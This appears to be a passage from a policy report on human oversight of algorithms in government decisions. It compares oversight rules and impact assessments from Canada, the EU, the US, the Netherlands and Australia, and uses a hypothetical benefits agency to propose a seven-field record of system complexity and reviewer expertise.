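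The guidance also covers models that a bank buys. The vendor may keep the code secret, but the bank should still understand the model's design and performance and check that it remains accurate. When experts can't evaluate a model's theory, the regulators suggest that measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly changing. It also excludes simple arithmetic and most fixed rules. If the benefits agency were a bank, the guidance would cover its network but not its checklist or its agent. The agency would have to rely on its own governance for the agent, the hardest of the three to interpret. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, announces a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and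 agentic AI. Banks face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

In medicine, whether software needs regulation depends partly on the clinician's understanding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and Congress removed some software for supporting clinical decisions from that category in 2016, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify for this exclusion, the software has to meet several conditions. Under one of them, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software's provider must intend health professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when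 they diagnose or treat a particular patient. If software does not meet the conditions, the FDA regulates it as a device, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

The law accepts a clinician's own review in place of the regulator's. If a doctor can't follow the basis for the software's advice, she can still use it, but the FDA can regulate it. This is close to London's view that testing can replace understanding. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the FDA regulates tools that read mammograms however clear their explanations are.

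The test concerns what the provider intends, and doctors might not actually do the review. The National Law Review advises developers who want the exemption to invest in labelling and screens that support independent judgment, and to show clinicians the relevant facts about the patient. But in the Michigan trial, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

### Do oversight rules ask for the impossible?

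The best-known criticism of these laws is based on such results. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned disputed US risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and the strictest required meaningful human involvement. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people could provide the oversight these documents called for.

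He argues that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight that the policies describe, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can buy a faulty algorithm, assign an officer to oversee it and claim to have dealt with the risk. When a claimant is harmed, the agency and the vendor can blame the officer.

The evidence on human performance is more mixed than that, as the experiments with bird pictures and brain scans showed. But the people who did well in those experiments were good at the task and had something they could check. Green's objection is strongest for officers who review many findings quickly, as they would at many agencies.

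Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 is meant especially for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as risk management and accuracy. When it proposed the Act, the Commission called human oversight and those other measures "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. This reply answers Green's objection only if authorities enforce the other requirements strictly and do not excuse a high error rate on the assumption that an officer will catch the errors.

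AESIA offers the most practical answer. It recommends a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, to see whether officials notice. It also wants training to end in an evaluation, and the system to record both what it proposed and what the official decided. An agency using the system could then measure whether its officials catch mistakes. However, AESIA allows the forced error mode only in test environments, where officials may be more alert than in their daily work.

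Other parts of the guide show why Green worries. AESIA accepts that systems often take too many actions for a person to intervene in each one, but it still usually recommends this for high-risk systems, even at high volume. To do this for 5,000 findings a week, the agency would need 21 officers. AESIA also holds that the people who interact with the system have final responsibility for a prediction or decision. An officer could therefore be held responsible for a network that she did not choose and can't understand.

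Making people responsible may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But an officer can check more only if she has the time and the evidence, so the agency has to be accountable for providing them.

Human judgment is also useful for a reason that has little to do with catching errors. Green accepts that government decisions should respond to individual circumstances, which fixed rules can't do. The computer correctly applied the rule that stopped the Australian job seekers' payments, whereas an official could have asked why someone had missed the activities. That is a strong reason to keep people in such decisions, but officials need discretion and the time to use it, which an approval button doesn't provide.

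Under Green's proposal, agencies could still use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Canada already requires human involvement in high-risk federal decisions, but Green would ask for proof that the involvement helps.

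AESIA's forced errors could supply some of that proof. Suppose the agency ran the test and its officers caught 40 per cent of the wrong findings. The AI Act requires "effective" oversight, so an authority could decide that 40 per cent is too low. But Article 14 sets no pass mark, and the agency would not need the public's approval to go ahead.

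## What do existing impact assessments ask about complexity and expertise?

An agency can explain how it plans to oversee an AI system in an impact assessment, a written examination of the system's risks and safeguards that it prepares before use and updates during use. The provider is responsible for the AI Act's technical documentation, but the organisation that will use the system usually writes the impact assessment. The assessment is therefore the natural place to record how hard the system is to follow and which staff can interpret its results. Existing forms cover the system's complexity much better than staff expertise.

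### Five questions about complexity

The Council on Criminal Justice, the US think tank behind the taxonomy of criminal justice tools, published *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* in 2026. This voluntary framework takes police forces, courts and prisons from defining a problem through to monitoring the system they buy. When an agency classifies a system, it fills in the Council on Criminal Justice's *System Complexity and Interpretability Assessment*, which describes complexity along four dimensions:

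- **Decision transparency:** whether the system follows documented rules that people can trace step by step, so that operators can explain an output.
- **Predictability and consistency:** whether the same inputs always give the same output, or the system can surprise its operators.
- **Validation difficulty:** whether ordinary testing will reveal errors. Images and free text make this harder, because people may disagree about the correct output.
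- **Adaptability:** whether the logic changes only when people reprogram it, or the system also learns from new data.

The assessors then answer five questions. The benefits agency might answer them like this for its three tools:

| Question | Checklist | Network | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you trace and explain each step to the output? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the same input always give the same output? | Yes | Yes | No |
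| Does the system use only structured data, not images, free text or audio? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are you confident you can fully validate its performance before deployment? | Yes | Partially | No |
| Is its logic fixed? | Yes | Yes, until someone retrains it | Partially, because the provider can replace the model |

"Yes, completely" points to lower complexity and "no or with great difficulty" to higher complexity. "Partially" points to neither, and the Council gives no rule for combining the answers. The checklist and the agent are easy to classify, but the network has three yeses, one no and one "partially". The agency must still classify the network as lower or higher complexity overall, and two careful assessors could disagree. The Council calls its questions illustrative guides, so it probably meant to leave room for judgment. That also lets an agency that finds the extra safeguards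 expensive avoid them by choosing lower complexity.

For a less complex system, the Council recommends auditing the rules, verifying calculations and outputs, and carrying out ordinary quality assurance. For a more complex one, the agency should demand explanations of individual cases, have independent experts validate the system, and keep validating it after launch. The vendor should also provide training, repairs and updates for the life of the contract.

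Complexity can also raise a system's risk rating, because errors in an opaque system may be harder to detect. The Council treats a system as a substantial risk if, for example, it directly affects access to services, as the agency's network and agent do. A system that is both complex and a substantial risk needs continuous monitoring with immediate alerts, and the agency must be able to freeze it.

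Since explanations can mislead officers, independent validation is the more dependable safeguard. It tests whether the results are right.

### Who has to be able to answer?

The Council's first question is whether "you" can trace the system's steps, so the answer depends on who fills in the form. An officer without the checklist's card would answer no, and so would an analyst examining the network. The form records the same answer for both, although the officer only needs to see the card and the network needs more testing.

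None of the five questions asks who has the expertise to interpret the system's outputs, though the framework's other appendices partly cover this. A readiness worksheet asks whether the organisation has staff with the expertise to evaluate, implement and monitor an AI system and, if not, whether it has budgeted for outside consultants. It also asks whether the organisation can train staff on AI's limitations. The Council advises organisations to pause if the worksheet reveals significant gaps and they have no plan to close them.

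But organisations complete the worksheet before they assess a particular tool. The agency could rate its expertise as high because its analyst has maintained the checklist for ten years, even if no one can judge the agent's findings.

The assessment team may also lack the right people. For every system, the Council recommends an operational leader, a legal expert and end-users. For substantial-risk systems, it adds a sector specialist and community representatives, plus a technical expert if the system is complex. The agency is supposed to assemble this team first, assess complexity two steps later and settle the risk level after that. A team without a technical expert may therefore have to decide whether the system is complex enough to need one. The Council doesn't recommend a technical expert for a complex system with a low risk rating.

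The Council on Criminal Justice's *Classification Memorandum Template* has fields for the team members' names and the system's complexity profile, but none for who can interpret the outputs. The closest entry is in a later implementation memo, where the agency states who will review the outputs, how often, with what authority, and whether they must do so before the system acts or can do so afterwards. This last item covers the level of automation, which the complexity questions leave out.

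The agency could complete both memos without recording what the reviewer has to know. The Council does expect every operator to be trained on the system's limitations, known failure modes and automation bias, and expects agencies to evaluate whether the training works. Its definition of meaningful human oversight includes sufficient time, which an officer with 500 findings a week doesn't have. The Council's task force's questions for future work include what minimum expertise an agency should have before it adopts AI and how small agencies can get independent advice.

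Its rules on updating are more specific. Agencies should reassess substantial-risk systems every year and low-risk systems before renewing the contract. They should start a new assessment at once if an update changes the system's core functions or decision logic, if they apply the system to a new population, or if its performance gets worse. The contract should entitle the agency to notice of every change and let it refuse updates that alter the system's risks. These terms would bar the provider of the agency's agent from replacing the model without notice.

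### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments have to complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets their administrative rules. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. It applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including systems that only follow rules, so the benefits agency's checklist would need an assessment if the agency were a Canadian department.

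The risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The algorithm area covers how well the system can explain its outputs, whether it will learn as people use it, and how it uses protected characteristics such as race. An older version of the questionnaire worded the item on opacity as "The algorithmic process will be difficult to interpret or to explain". In the current version, the nine questions about the algorithm are worth at most 15 points in total, so even an unexplainable system can't get more than 9 per cent of the available points for its algorithm. The impact and data areas together account for almost two-thirds of the points.

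This weighting is defensible, since an opaque system that sorts office mail is less dangerous than an interpretable one that stops people's income. But the score adds opacity and impact separately, so an opaque algorithm gets the same points for opacity whether it sorts mail or suspends benefits, even though opacity does far more harm in the second case.

A department deducts 15 per cent from its raw score only if it earns at least 62 of the 77 points (80 per cent) available on the mitigation questions. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75 and Level IV above that.

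Suppose the agency's agent has a raw score of 90, or 53 per cent. With 61 mitigation points it stays at Level III, but with 62 the score falls to 76.5 (90 × 0.85), or 45 per cent, and the agent drops to Level II.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches requirements to each level. In its 2023 text, they were:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
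|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system's design and functions | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |
| Human involvement | Not required for a decision | Not required for a decision | Set points for human intervention, and a person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
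| Explanation | Published general explanation | Also an explanation to the client when the decision denies a benefit or service | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |

(A department could also meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.)

Under these rules, one extra mitigation point would have let the agency's agent suspend payments without an officer making the final decision. The agency could have earned that point with a better audit trail or a privacy measure, neither of which helps an officer notice a wrong finding. The thresholds are simple to apply, but a small change in score near one of them can remove an important safeguard.

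The instructions also tell departments to "select the lowest score option" if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate risk, because an official who doesn't know whether her department's algorithm is hard to explain adds nothing to the risk score. A lower score can mean less training for the staff who have to use the system. The Secretariat recommends filling in the form with a multidisciplinary team, which should reduce the number of unknown answers.

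The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024) proposed closing some of these gaps. Employees working with systems at all four levels would get training suited to their roles, and at Levels III and IV the training would recur and cover technical subjects such as machine learning. At Levels I and II people would help with quality assurance and could override decisions. Departments would also have to document complaints and overrides and use them to correct problems. Outside experts would review the assessment as well as the system.

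These were draft changes, but the Secretariat seems to have adopted at least part of the proposal. Under the assessment's current instructions, departments are to "review, approve and update" their published assessments, and the approval step appears in the draft but not in the 2023 text. Departments complete the assessment when they begin to design a system and again before it goes live. They then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

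### A machine-learning model at Level I

Canadian departments publish their assessments, so outsiders can see how officials answer the questions. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a task similar to the benefits agency's. Officers may have to recalculate an Employment Insurance benefit when new information arrives about a claim. The department has had about 300,000 of these recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

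The department trained a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It could then close the claims with no predicted change and send the rest to officers. The department completed an older version of the questionnaire, in which the project had a raw score of 30 and was rated Level I.

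The department answered "No" when asked whether the algorithm was difficult to interpret or explain, which added no points. But it also answered "No" when asked whether the system could give reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required.

Both answers may be honest, because officials may understand in general what the forest does without being able to say why it put one claim in the "no change" group. But the item doesn't specify who should find the process easy to interpret, and an officer who has to justify a closed claim could reasonably have answered "Yes".

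On the current scale, a "Yes" would probably not have changed the outcome. The project's raw score of 30 out of 169 is 18 per cent. To reach Level II, it would have needed about 13 more points from this one answer, and the nine questions about the algorithm are worth only 15 points in total.

Because the project was at Level I, the department did not need peer review, staff training or a notice to claimants. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, only projects at Level II and above must have a review. No outside expert therefore had to check the "No" answer, which was one of the inputs to the score that exempted the project from review.

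A reviewer might also have questioned the department's report that the model identifies claims with no change in benefits "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that nine in ten claims labelled "no change" really have none. In that case, closing 10,000 of them would leave about 1,000 claimants with the wrong benefit. It could also mean that the model finds nine in ten of the unchanged claims, which isn't enough to work out how many claims with a real change the model closes by mistake. The department says the worst case is closing a claim that deserved a higher rate, but it expects the model to have little or no economic impact.

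As safeguards, the department's officers checked a random selection of the "no change" claims by hand and recalculated any claim if the claimant asked about it. Random checks are the better protection, because a claimant who receives no notice may never think to ask. The system also recorded which version of the model handled each claim, and officers could override its results.

This published assessment had no question about whether officers could interpret the model's output. The department described the output in its own words and listed the internal offices it had consulted, including legal services and program policy. Only the directive's training requirement addressed expertise, and it required no training at Level I.

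### Dutch, Australian, British and international approaches

In the Netherlands, the interior ministry commissioned Utrecht University to develop the *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2021). A team works through its questions together and gets no score. The questions cover whether the algorithm learns by itself, how explainable it is, what role people play in decisions based on its output, and whether the organisation has enough qualified staff to manage, review and adjust it. The staffing question comes closer to filling the gap in the Canadian form, although someone qualified to adjust a model may still not know benefits law. The Dutch infrastructure ministry has a separate AI impact assessment for its own projects, which also covers technical robustness and accountability.

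The Australian Government's AI impact assessment tool starts with a short risk rating, and officials can stop there if every risk is low. The full version follows the country's AI ethics principles, including explainability, contestability and accountability, and asks whether the people who operate the system have enough skill and training. This would be an obvious place for the benefits agency to record expertise in the system separately from general AI training.

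*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is guidance on explanation and has no score either. It lists six types of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, and the system's safety and performance. It also advises organisations to train the staff who will use the results. According to EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, the ICO has since consulted on draft guidance that covers automated decisions more broadly and reflects recent changes to UK data protection law.

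ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), a voluntary international standard, explains how to carry out and document an AI impact assessment. The assessment covers the system, its data and models, the setting in which people use it and those it may affect. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, so two agencies could follow the standard and reach different conclusions about the same system.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) focuses on the reviewers. Its checklist lets EU institutions rate the maturity of their human oversight of automated decisions. The EDPS expects formal, fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. In every case, it wants institutions to define and document the oversight and support it with training and technical safeguards. An agency could use the checklist alongside the Council's five questions, which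 have the opposite emphasis.

The table compares the four instruments that give a deployer set questions to work through before it uses a system:

| | Council on Criminal Justice | Canada | Dutch fundamental rights assessment | Australian Government tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Five questions on tracing, consistency, type of data, validation and change | Questions on explaining outputs and on learning during use | Type of algorithm and how explainable it is | Explainability |
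| Level of automation | Whether liberty decisions lack human review, and whether review comes before or after action | Whether the system assists or replaces an official's judgment | What part people play in the decision | How people oversee the system and step in |
| Reviewers' expertise | The organisation's general expertise and capacity for training | Training that the directive sets by impact level | Whether there are enough qualified staff to manage, review and adjust the algorithm | Whether operators have enough skill and training |
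| Updates | Yearly for substantial risk, before contract renewal for low risk, and after major changes | On a schedule, and when functions or scope change | How the organisation will evaluate and audit the algorithm | When the use of the system changes significantly |
| What the answers trigger | Higher complexity brings case-by-case explanations, independent validation and continued checks | Points set an impact level, which determines peer review, training, human involvement and explanation | Discussion and a decision by the team, with no score | A risk above low leads to the full assessment |

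## What should an assessment record, and does recording it help?

None of these instruments has a single place for an agency to record both how hard a system is to follow and what its staff must know to interpret the results. Adding one would mean more paperwork for busy people, so an agency should know what it would gain.

### Why write it down?

The complexity of a system affects how much testing it needs. An analyst can test the checklist on all four possible claims in a few minutes. To test the network, she needs a large sample of old claims that includes plenty of self-employed people, because it does badly on them. The agent also needs repeated runs, because its findings vary from run to run. Five runs on each of 300 claims would produce 1,500 findings, which would take 250 hours to check at ten minutes each. If nobody has recorded that the findings vary, the agency may run each claim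 once and consider the testing complete.

The agency pays for the tests, so it has a reason to call its system simple, and this weakens the assessment. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) studied three editions of a public list of AI uses that the US government compiles from its agencies' answers to a questionnaire, in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 edition. One part of the Justice Department classed it as high-impact, which brings extra questions about safeguards, and another part did not. An agency has less room for such choices if it records facts, such as whether the system always gives the same finding for the same claim, instead of an overall label.

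Listing what reviewers must know can reveal, before a purchase, that nobody knows it. Suppose the agency's managers ask who could tell whether the agent has used the right tax year, and the only answer is a lawyer who retires in March. They can train someone, hire someone or decide against the agent, all of which is easier before they sign a contract. But the agency depends on the provider for much of the information, and the provider may not have it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed vendors for *Disclosure or Marketing?*, and some had built their products on other companies' models and could not find out what data had gone into them.

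A record can also help people to contest decisions. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined Avola, a tool that applies written welfare rules and advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who is eligible for benefits. The city's public register shows that officials completed a fundamental rights assessment, but not what they found. The researchers obtained a copy. Where the form asked for error metrics, officials had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". They also mentioned legal tests without describing them. An ombudsman who received a complaint about Avola could learn very little from this document. (The researchers reached that view by working through possible failures, with help from eight people in the city government, ombudsman offices and campaign groups. They didn't follow a real complaint.)

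Outsiders do use better documents when they can get them. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* describes how the immigration lawyer William Tao read an unusually detailed analysis that Canada's immigration department had published alongside an assessment. The analysis helped him and other lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants. A court could also use the agency's record. If officers need ten minutes to check a finding and the logs show that they approved most findings in 40 seconds, a claimant has evidence that nobody reviewed her case properly. But the record describes the system in general, so the claimant still has to find out what happened to her own claim, and she will probably need a lawyer's help.

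The ten-minute figure also helps settle who is responsible for an error. If a manager allows 4.8 minutes for a check that takes ten, an officer who misses a wrong tax year has a defence, and the manager has to explain the time limit. But managers can also shift the blame to the officer, as Green warned, by pointing to her signature under "training completed". The record doesn't settle legal liability, which depends on the law and the contract.

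An agency can also use an old record to see when an update means it needs more staff. Suppose two officers have 9.6 minutes to check each of 500 findings a week, and the provider then extends the agent to read bank statements. Checking a finding now takes 16 minutes, so the work needs more than three officers. The findings look the same on the screen, so without the earlier figure the agency may not notice that it is short of staff. It can make this comparison only if someone keeps the old record. In 2024 the US Department of Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' race, age and socioeconomic status. Das and colleagues found those entries blank in the 2025 list, with no indication that the system had changed.

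### What goes in each field

Das and colleagues recommend that agencies document human oversight as a set of conditions, including when review happens, what evidence reviewers get, whether they can reject an output, and what training and time they have. The benefits agency could combine these conditions with a description of the system's complexity in a seven-field record.

The entry on what people can trace should name the person and the task. "An analyst can rerun a claim with one fact changed" is useful, unlike "The model is explainable", because an auditor can ask to see it done. The entry on what varies should cover differences between runs as well as between versions.

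The agency should list everything the system does that takes effect before a person looks at it. If the assessment records only that "a human is in the loop", a reader can't know whether a claimant loses her money before or after an officer reads the file. In 2024 the US government asked its agencies whether each AI use could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60 per cent of the answers were no. It dropped the question in 2025.

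The assessment should state what reviewers must know in terms specific enough to test, covering both the benefit rules and how the system tends to behave. It may be right to record that some reviewers need to know nothing about the score. Canada's immigration department uses an automated system to sort applications for visitor visas and approve the eligibility of some applicants. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that the officers who make the final decisions don't see the system's rules or its analysis, so it can't sway them directly, but someone else then has to know how it works.

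A certificate of attendance doesn't show that officers know these things. The agency should test them on old claims and record how many wrong results they caught and how many right ones they rejected. The test also shows how long a proper check takes, which the agency can compare with the time officers have.

The last field lists the changes that reopen the assessment. The Canadian and US criminal justice rules for updating assessments cover changes to the system and its use, but the agency should also list changes in staff and workload. If a lawyer leaves, the agency may have no one who can interpret the system's results, even if the provider hasn't changed the system.

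All the entries in this example are illustrative:

| Field | Checklist | Network | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can trace | Any officer with the card can work out the score in a minute | An analyst can rerun a claim with one fact changed, but can't follow the whole calculation | An analyst can see which records the agent fetched, but not why it chose suspension |
| What varies | Nothing, until the agency changes the points | Nothing, until the provider retrains it (every six months) | The finding, which changed on a second run for 18 of 200 claims |
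| Steps that run unattended | None | Scoring; nobody reviews claims below 50 unless a random check picks them | Fetching records, reading letters and writing the finding; an officer approves each suspension |
| What the reviewer must know | Which small payments the law ignores, and that the checklist counts them | The same payment rules, that a score is not a probability, and that scores for self-employed people are unreliable | Which payments and tax year count, and that the agent misreads blurred letters |
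| How the agency tested this | Ten officers caught 52 of 60 wrong flags and rejected 6 of 120 right ones | Ten officers caught 61 of 100 wrong scores and rejected 10 of 200 right ones | Ten officers caught 55 of 100 wrong findings and rejected 16 of 200 right ones |
| Minutes per case | 3 needed, 6 available | 6 needed, 6 available | 10 needed, 4.8 available |
| Changes that reopen the assessment | New points, or a change in the law on small payments | Retraining, a new benefit, or many more self-employed claimants | A new model or type of document, over 600 findings a week, or the benefits lawyer's departure |

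The agent's column shows that officers have less than half the time they need. More time alone won't be enough, because the officers in the test caught only 55 per cent of the wrong findings. If 50 of each week's 500 findings are wrong, 22 or 23 would still get past officers who spent ten minutes on each.

Producing those test results would take officers about 50 hours, at ten minutes for each of 300 findings. That's a lot for a small agency, though less than the 83 hours needed for a full review of one week's findings. Filling in the checklist's column takes about an afternoon, and an agency could reasonably shorten the record further for a tool that affects nobody's income.

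### How completely do people fill in such records?

The US list grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Agencies had to answer questions about training and possible harm only for high-impact uses already in operation. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established operator training for 18.1 per cent of these uses, but did not explain what operators learned about interpreting or overriding outputs. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of the uses (44.9 per cent).

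These figures depend heavily on a few agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102 blanks and also skipped the training question every time, while the Justice Department always reported training as in progress. Veterans Affairs later completed its answers for most of its uses and moved the others to categories that don't require them. A blank may therefore mean that an agency was late, not that its staff had no training, but neither patients nor readers of the 2025 list can tell which.

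Canada has a similar gap. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in the federal government's first AI register and found that departments rarely specified how workers learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures. The register fields it describes cover matters such as a system's users, capabilities, data and vendor, so a department could complete its entry without mentioning training.

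Few Canadian impact assessments are public. Kaye counted 22 in 2024, five years after the requirement took effect, and nearly half came from the immigration department. Das and colleagues cite another count, which found public assessments for 4 per cent of 303 automated tools. That is about 12 tools, so the two counts probably used different lists or dates. Some of the 303 tools may not have been subject to the requirement, so 4 per cent may understate compliance.

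Providers' documents often leave out the information a reviewer most needs. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a fact sheet with 23 open questions. Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Sixteen vendors got the top score for explaining what their tool is for, but 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. One vendor that did give a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Vendors complete the sheets voluntarily and many treat them as advertising, so a compulsory form might produce better answers.

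Advertising is less likely to explain the gaps in model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found them unevenly informative. Das and colleagues, who cite that analysis, report that developers were least likely to complete the sections on limitations and evaluation. Those sections are harder to write than a description of what a system is for, because finding where it fails takes testing.

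New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules specify what auditors should report but let them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may leave some historical data out of an audit if they disclose the choice. Two employers could therefore both comply but publish results that can't be sensibly compared, so the number of published audits is a poor guide to whether the law works. Bias audits also don't test whether recruiters can interpret the tools' scores.

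### Do assessments change anything?

There is much less evidence on whether recording an assessment helps. In the Canadian visa case, the outside experts who peer-reviewed the department's decision trees praised their transparency but recommended experimenting with more complex models, such as neural networks. The department kept the trees because they were easier to explain. This shows that explainability can lead a government department to choose a simpler model, but it doesn't show that the impact assessment was the reason.

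de Troya and colleagues cite earlier research in which Dutch public registers had a "disciplinary effect", prompting organisations to take stock of their algorithms and the risks. That is plausible, and it may be the main benefit, but an organisation can take stock without fixing anything. Avola's assessment left its error rate unmeasured.

The closest thing to an experiment concerns model cards. *What's documented in AI?* describes adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and reports a moderate correlation with higher weekly downloads. Documentation may therefore affect which models people choose, but downloads can't show whether people then used those models more carefully.

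None of these studies compared the errors of assessed systems with those of similar unassessed systems. A government with many benefits offices could make that comparison by having a randomly chosen half start keeping the seven-field record a year before the rest. If 10 per cent of suspensions were wrongful without the record, researchers would have to check about 1,350 suspensions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 7 per cent. They would need to check more if error rates vary between offices.

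### Objections and replies

**Agencies assess their own systems.** Hasan, Brown and colleagues, who have assessed AI systems for companies, reserve the word "audit" in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* for an independent examination on behalf of the public or some other outside body. They use "assessment" for a service to the organisation that owns the system. To keep some independence, they agree the scope of an assessment with the client and then refuse to change it. An agency that assesses its own system has even less independence than they do.

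But outsiders don't know how the agency staffs its reviews, so the agency has to supply much of the record itself. It can write entries that others can check. An inspector can compare the minutes per case with the system's logs, and repeat the officers' test with 30 new findings. An agency that expects such an inspection has less reason to overstate how good its reviews are.

People will paste stock phrases into assessments, and some already do. When US agencies had to explain why uses that looked high-impact were not, they gave 109 justifications but only 69 different texts, and the Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. Replacing written answers with tick boxes isn't the solution. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises Canada's assessment for yes/no questions that leave officials no room to elaborate, including the one on whether an algorithm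 is hard to interpret. In the visa assessment, only nine of the 65 risk questions allowed a long answer.

A better format is a number with a sentence on how the agency obtained it. An official can still invent "55 of 100", but someone would notice if she copied it into 32 entries. Shared text is harmless where systems do share a safeguard, provided the agency marks it as shared, as Das and colleagues suggest.

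**Providers have secrets to protect.** Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they write to a US government agency may become public and reach a competitor. That fear is reasonable for prompts and training methods. But most of the record concerns the agency's own staff, time and procedures, and the agency can measure the system's errors on old claims without seeing any code. For the rest, it could keep a confidential version for inspectors and courts. The Council on Criminal Justice likewise wants agencies to treat its classification memo as a public record, with suitable protection for confidential material.

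**An impact score may not reflect the harm people suffer.** The Canadian immigration department rated its visa system's effect on applicants' rights as little or none, partly because the system can approve eligibility but never refuses anyone. Das and colleagues compared this rating with Reddit posts by visa applicants. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but the department had refused them visas. Others saw the official waiting time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. The posts don't show that the system caused these refusals or delays, and people who are happy with their visas have less reason to post. Still, the department's ratings don't capture how waiting affects families.

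The seven fields don't capture harm either. The agency should also record what happened to people after launch, such as how many suspensions it reversed and how long each claimant went without money. If it reversed 40 suspensions last year after an average of 19 days, those figures would measure some of the harm, but they would miss people who never complained. The agency would have to ask claimants to learn about those cases.

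An assessment should record complexity and risk separately, and the Council on Criminal Justice gives them separate fields in its memo. Avola follows written rules, but a mistake in one of them could still cause someone to lose her benefits, and an agency that tested only its complicated systems would neglect Avola. The checklist's record can be brief on tracing and testing, but if the agency ever connects the checklist to the payment system, it still needs to write down who can reverse a suspension.

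**The hardest objection to answer is that recording a need for expertise doesn't supply it.** An official told de Troya and colleagues that the staff who completed Avola's assessment probably lacked the expertise or resources to do it properly. The agencies that most need the record may therefore be the least able to complete it.

Two officials who oversee Canada's assessments told Kaye that the results improve when lawyers and subject specialists work on them with computer scientists. Early assessments often came from IT departments alone. This is the officials' impression of a process they run, but it fits the example of the small payments, where the lawyer and the analyst each know half of the problem, and filling in the record gives them a reason to meet.

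The agency also has to set consequences for leaving a field empty. It could bar any system from suspending payments until officers have taken the test and have the time they need. On the illustrative figures, the agent would fail the time requirement. The agency could still use it to fetch records and have officers write the findings themselves.
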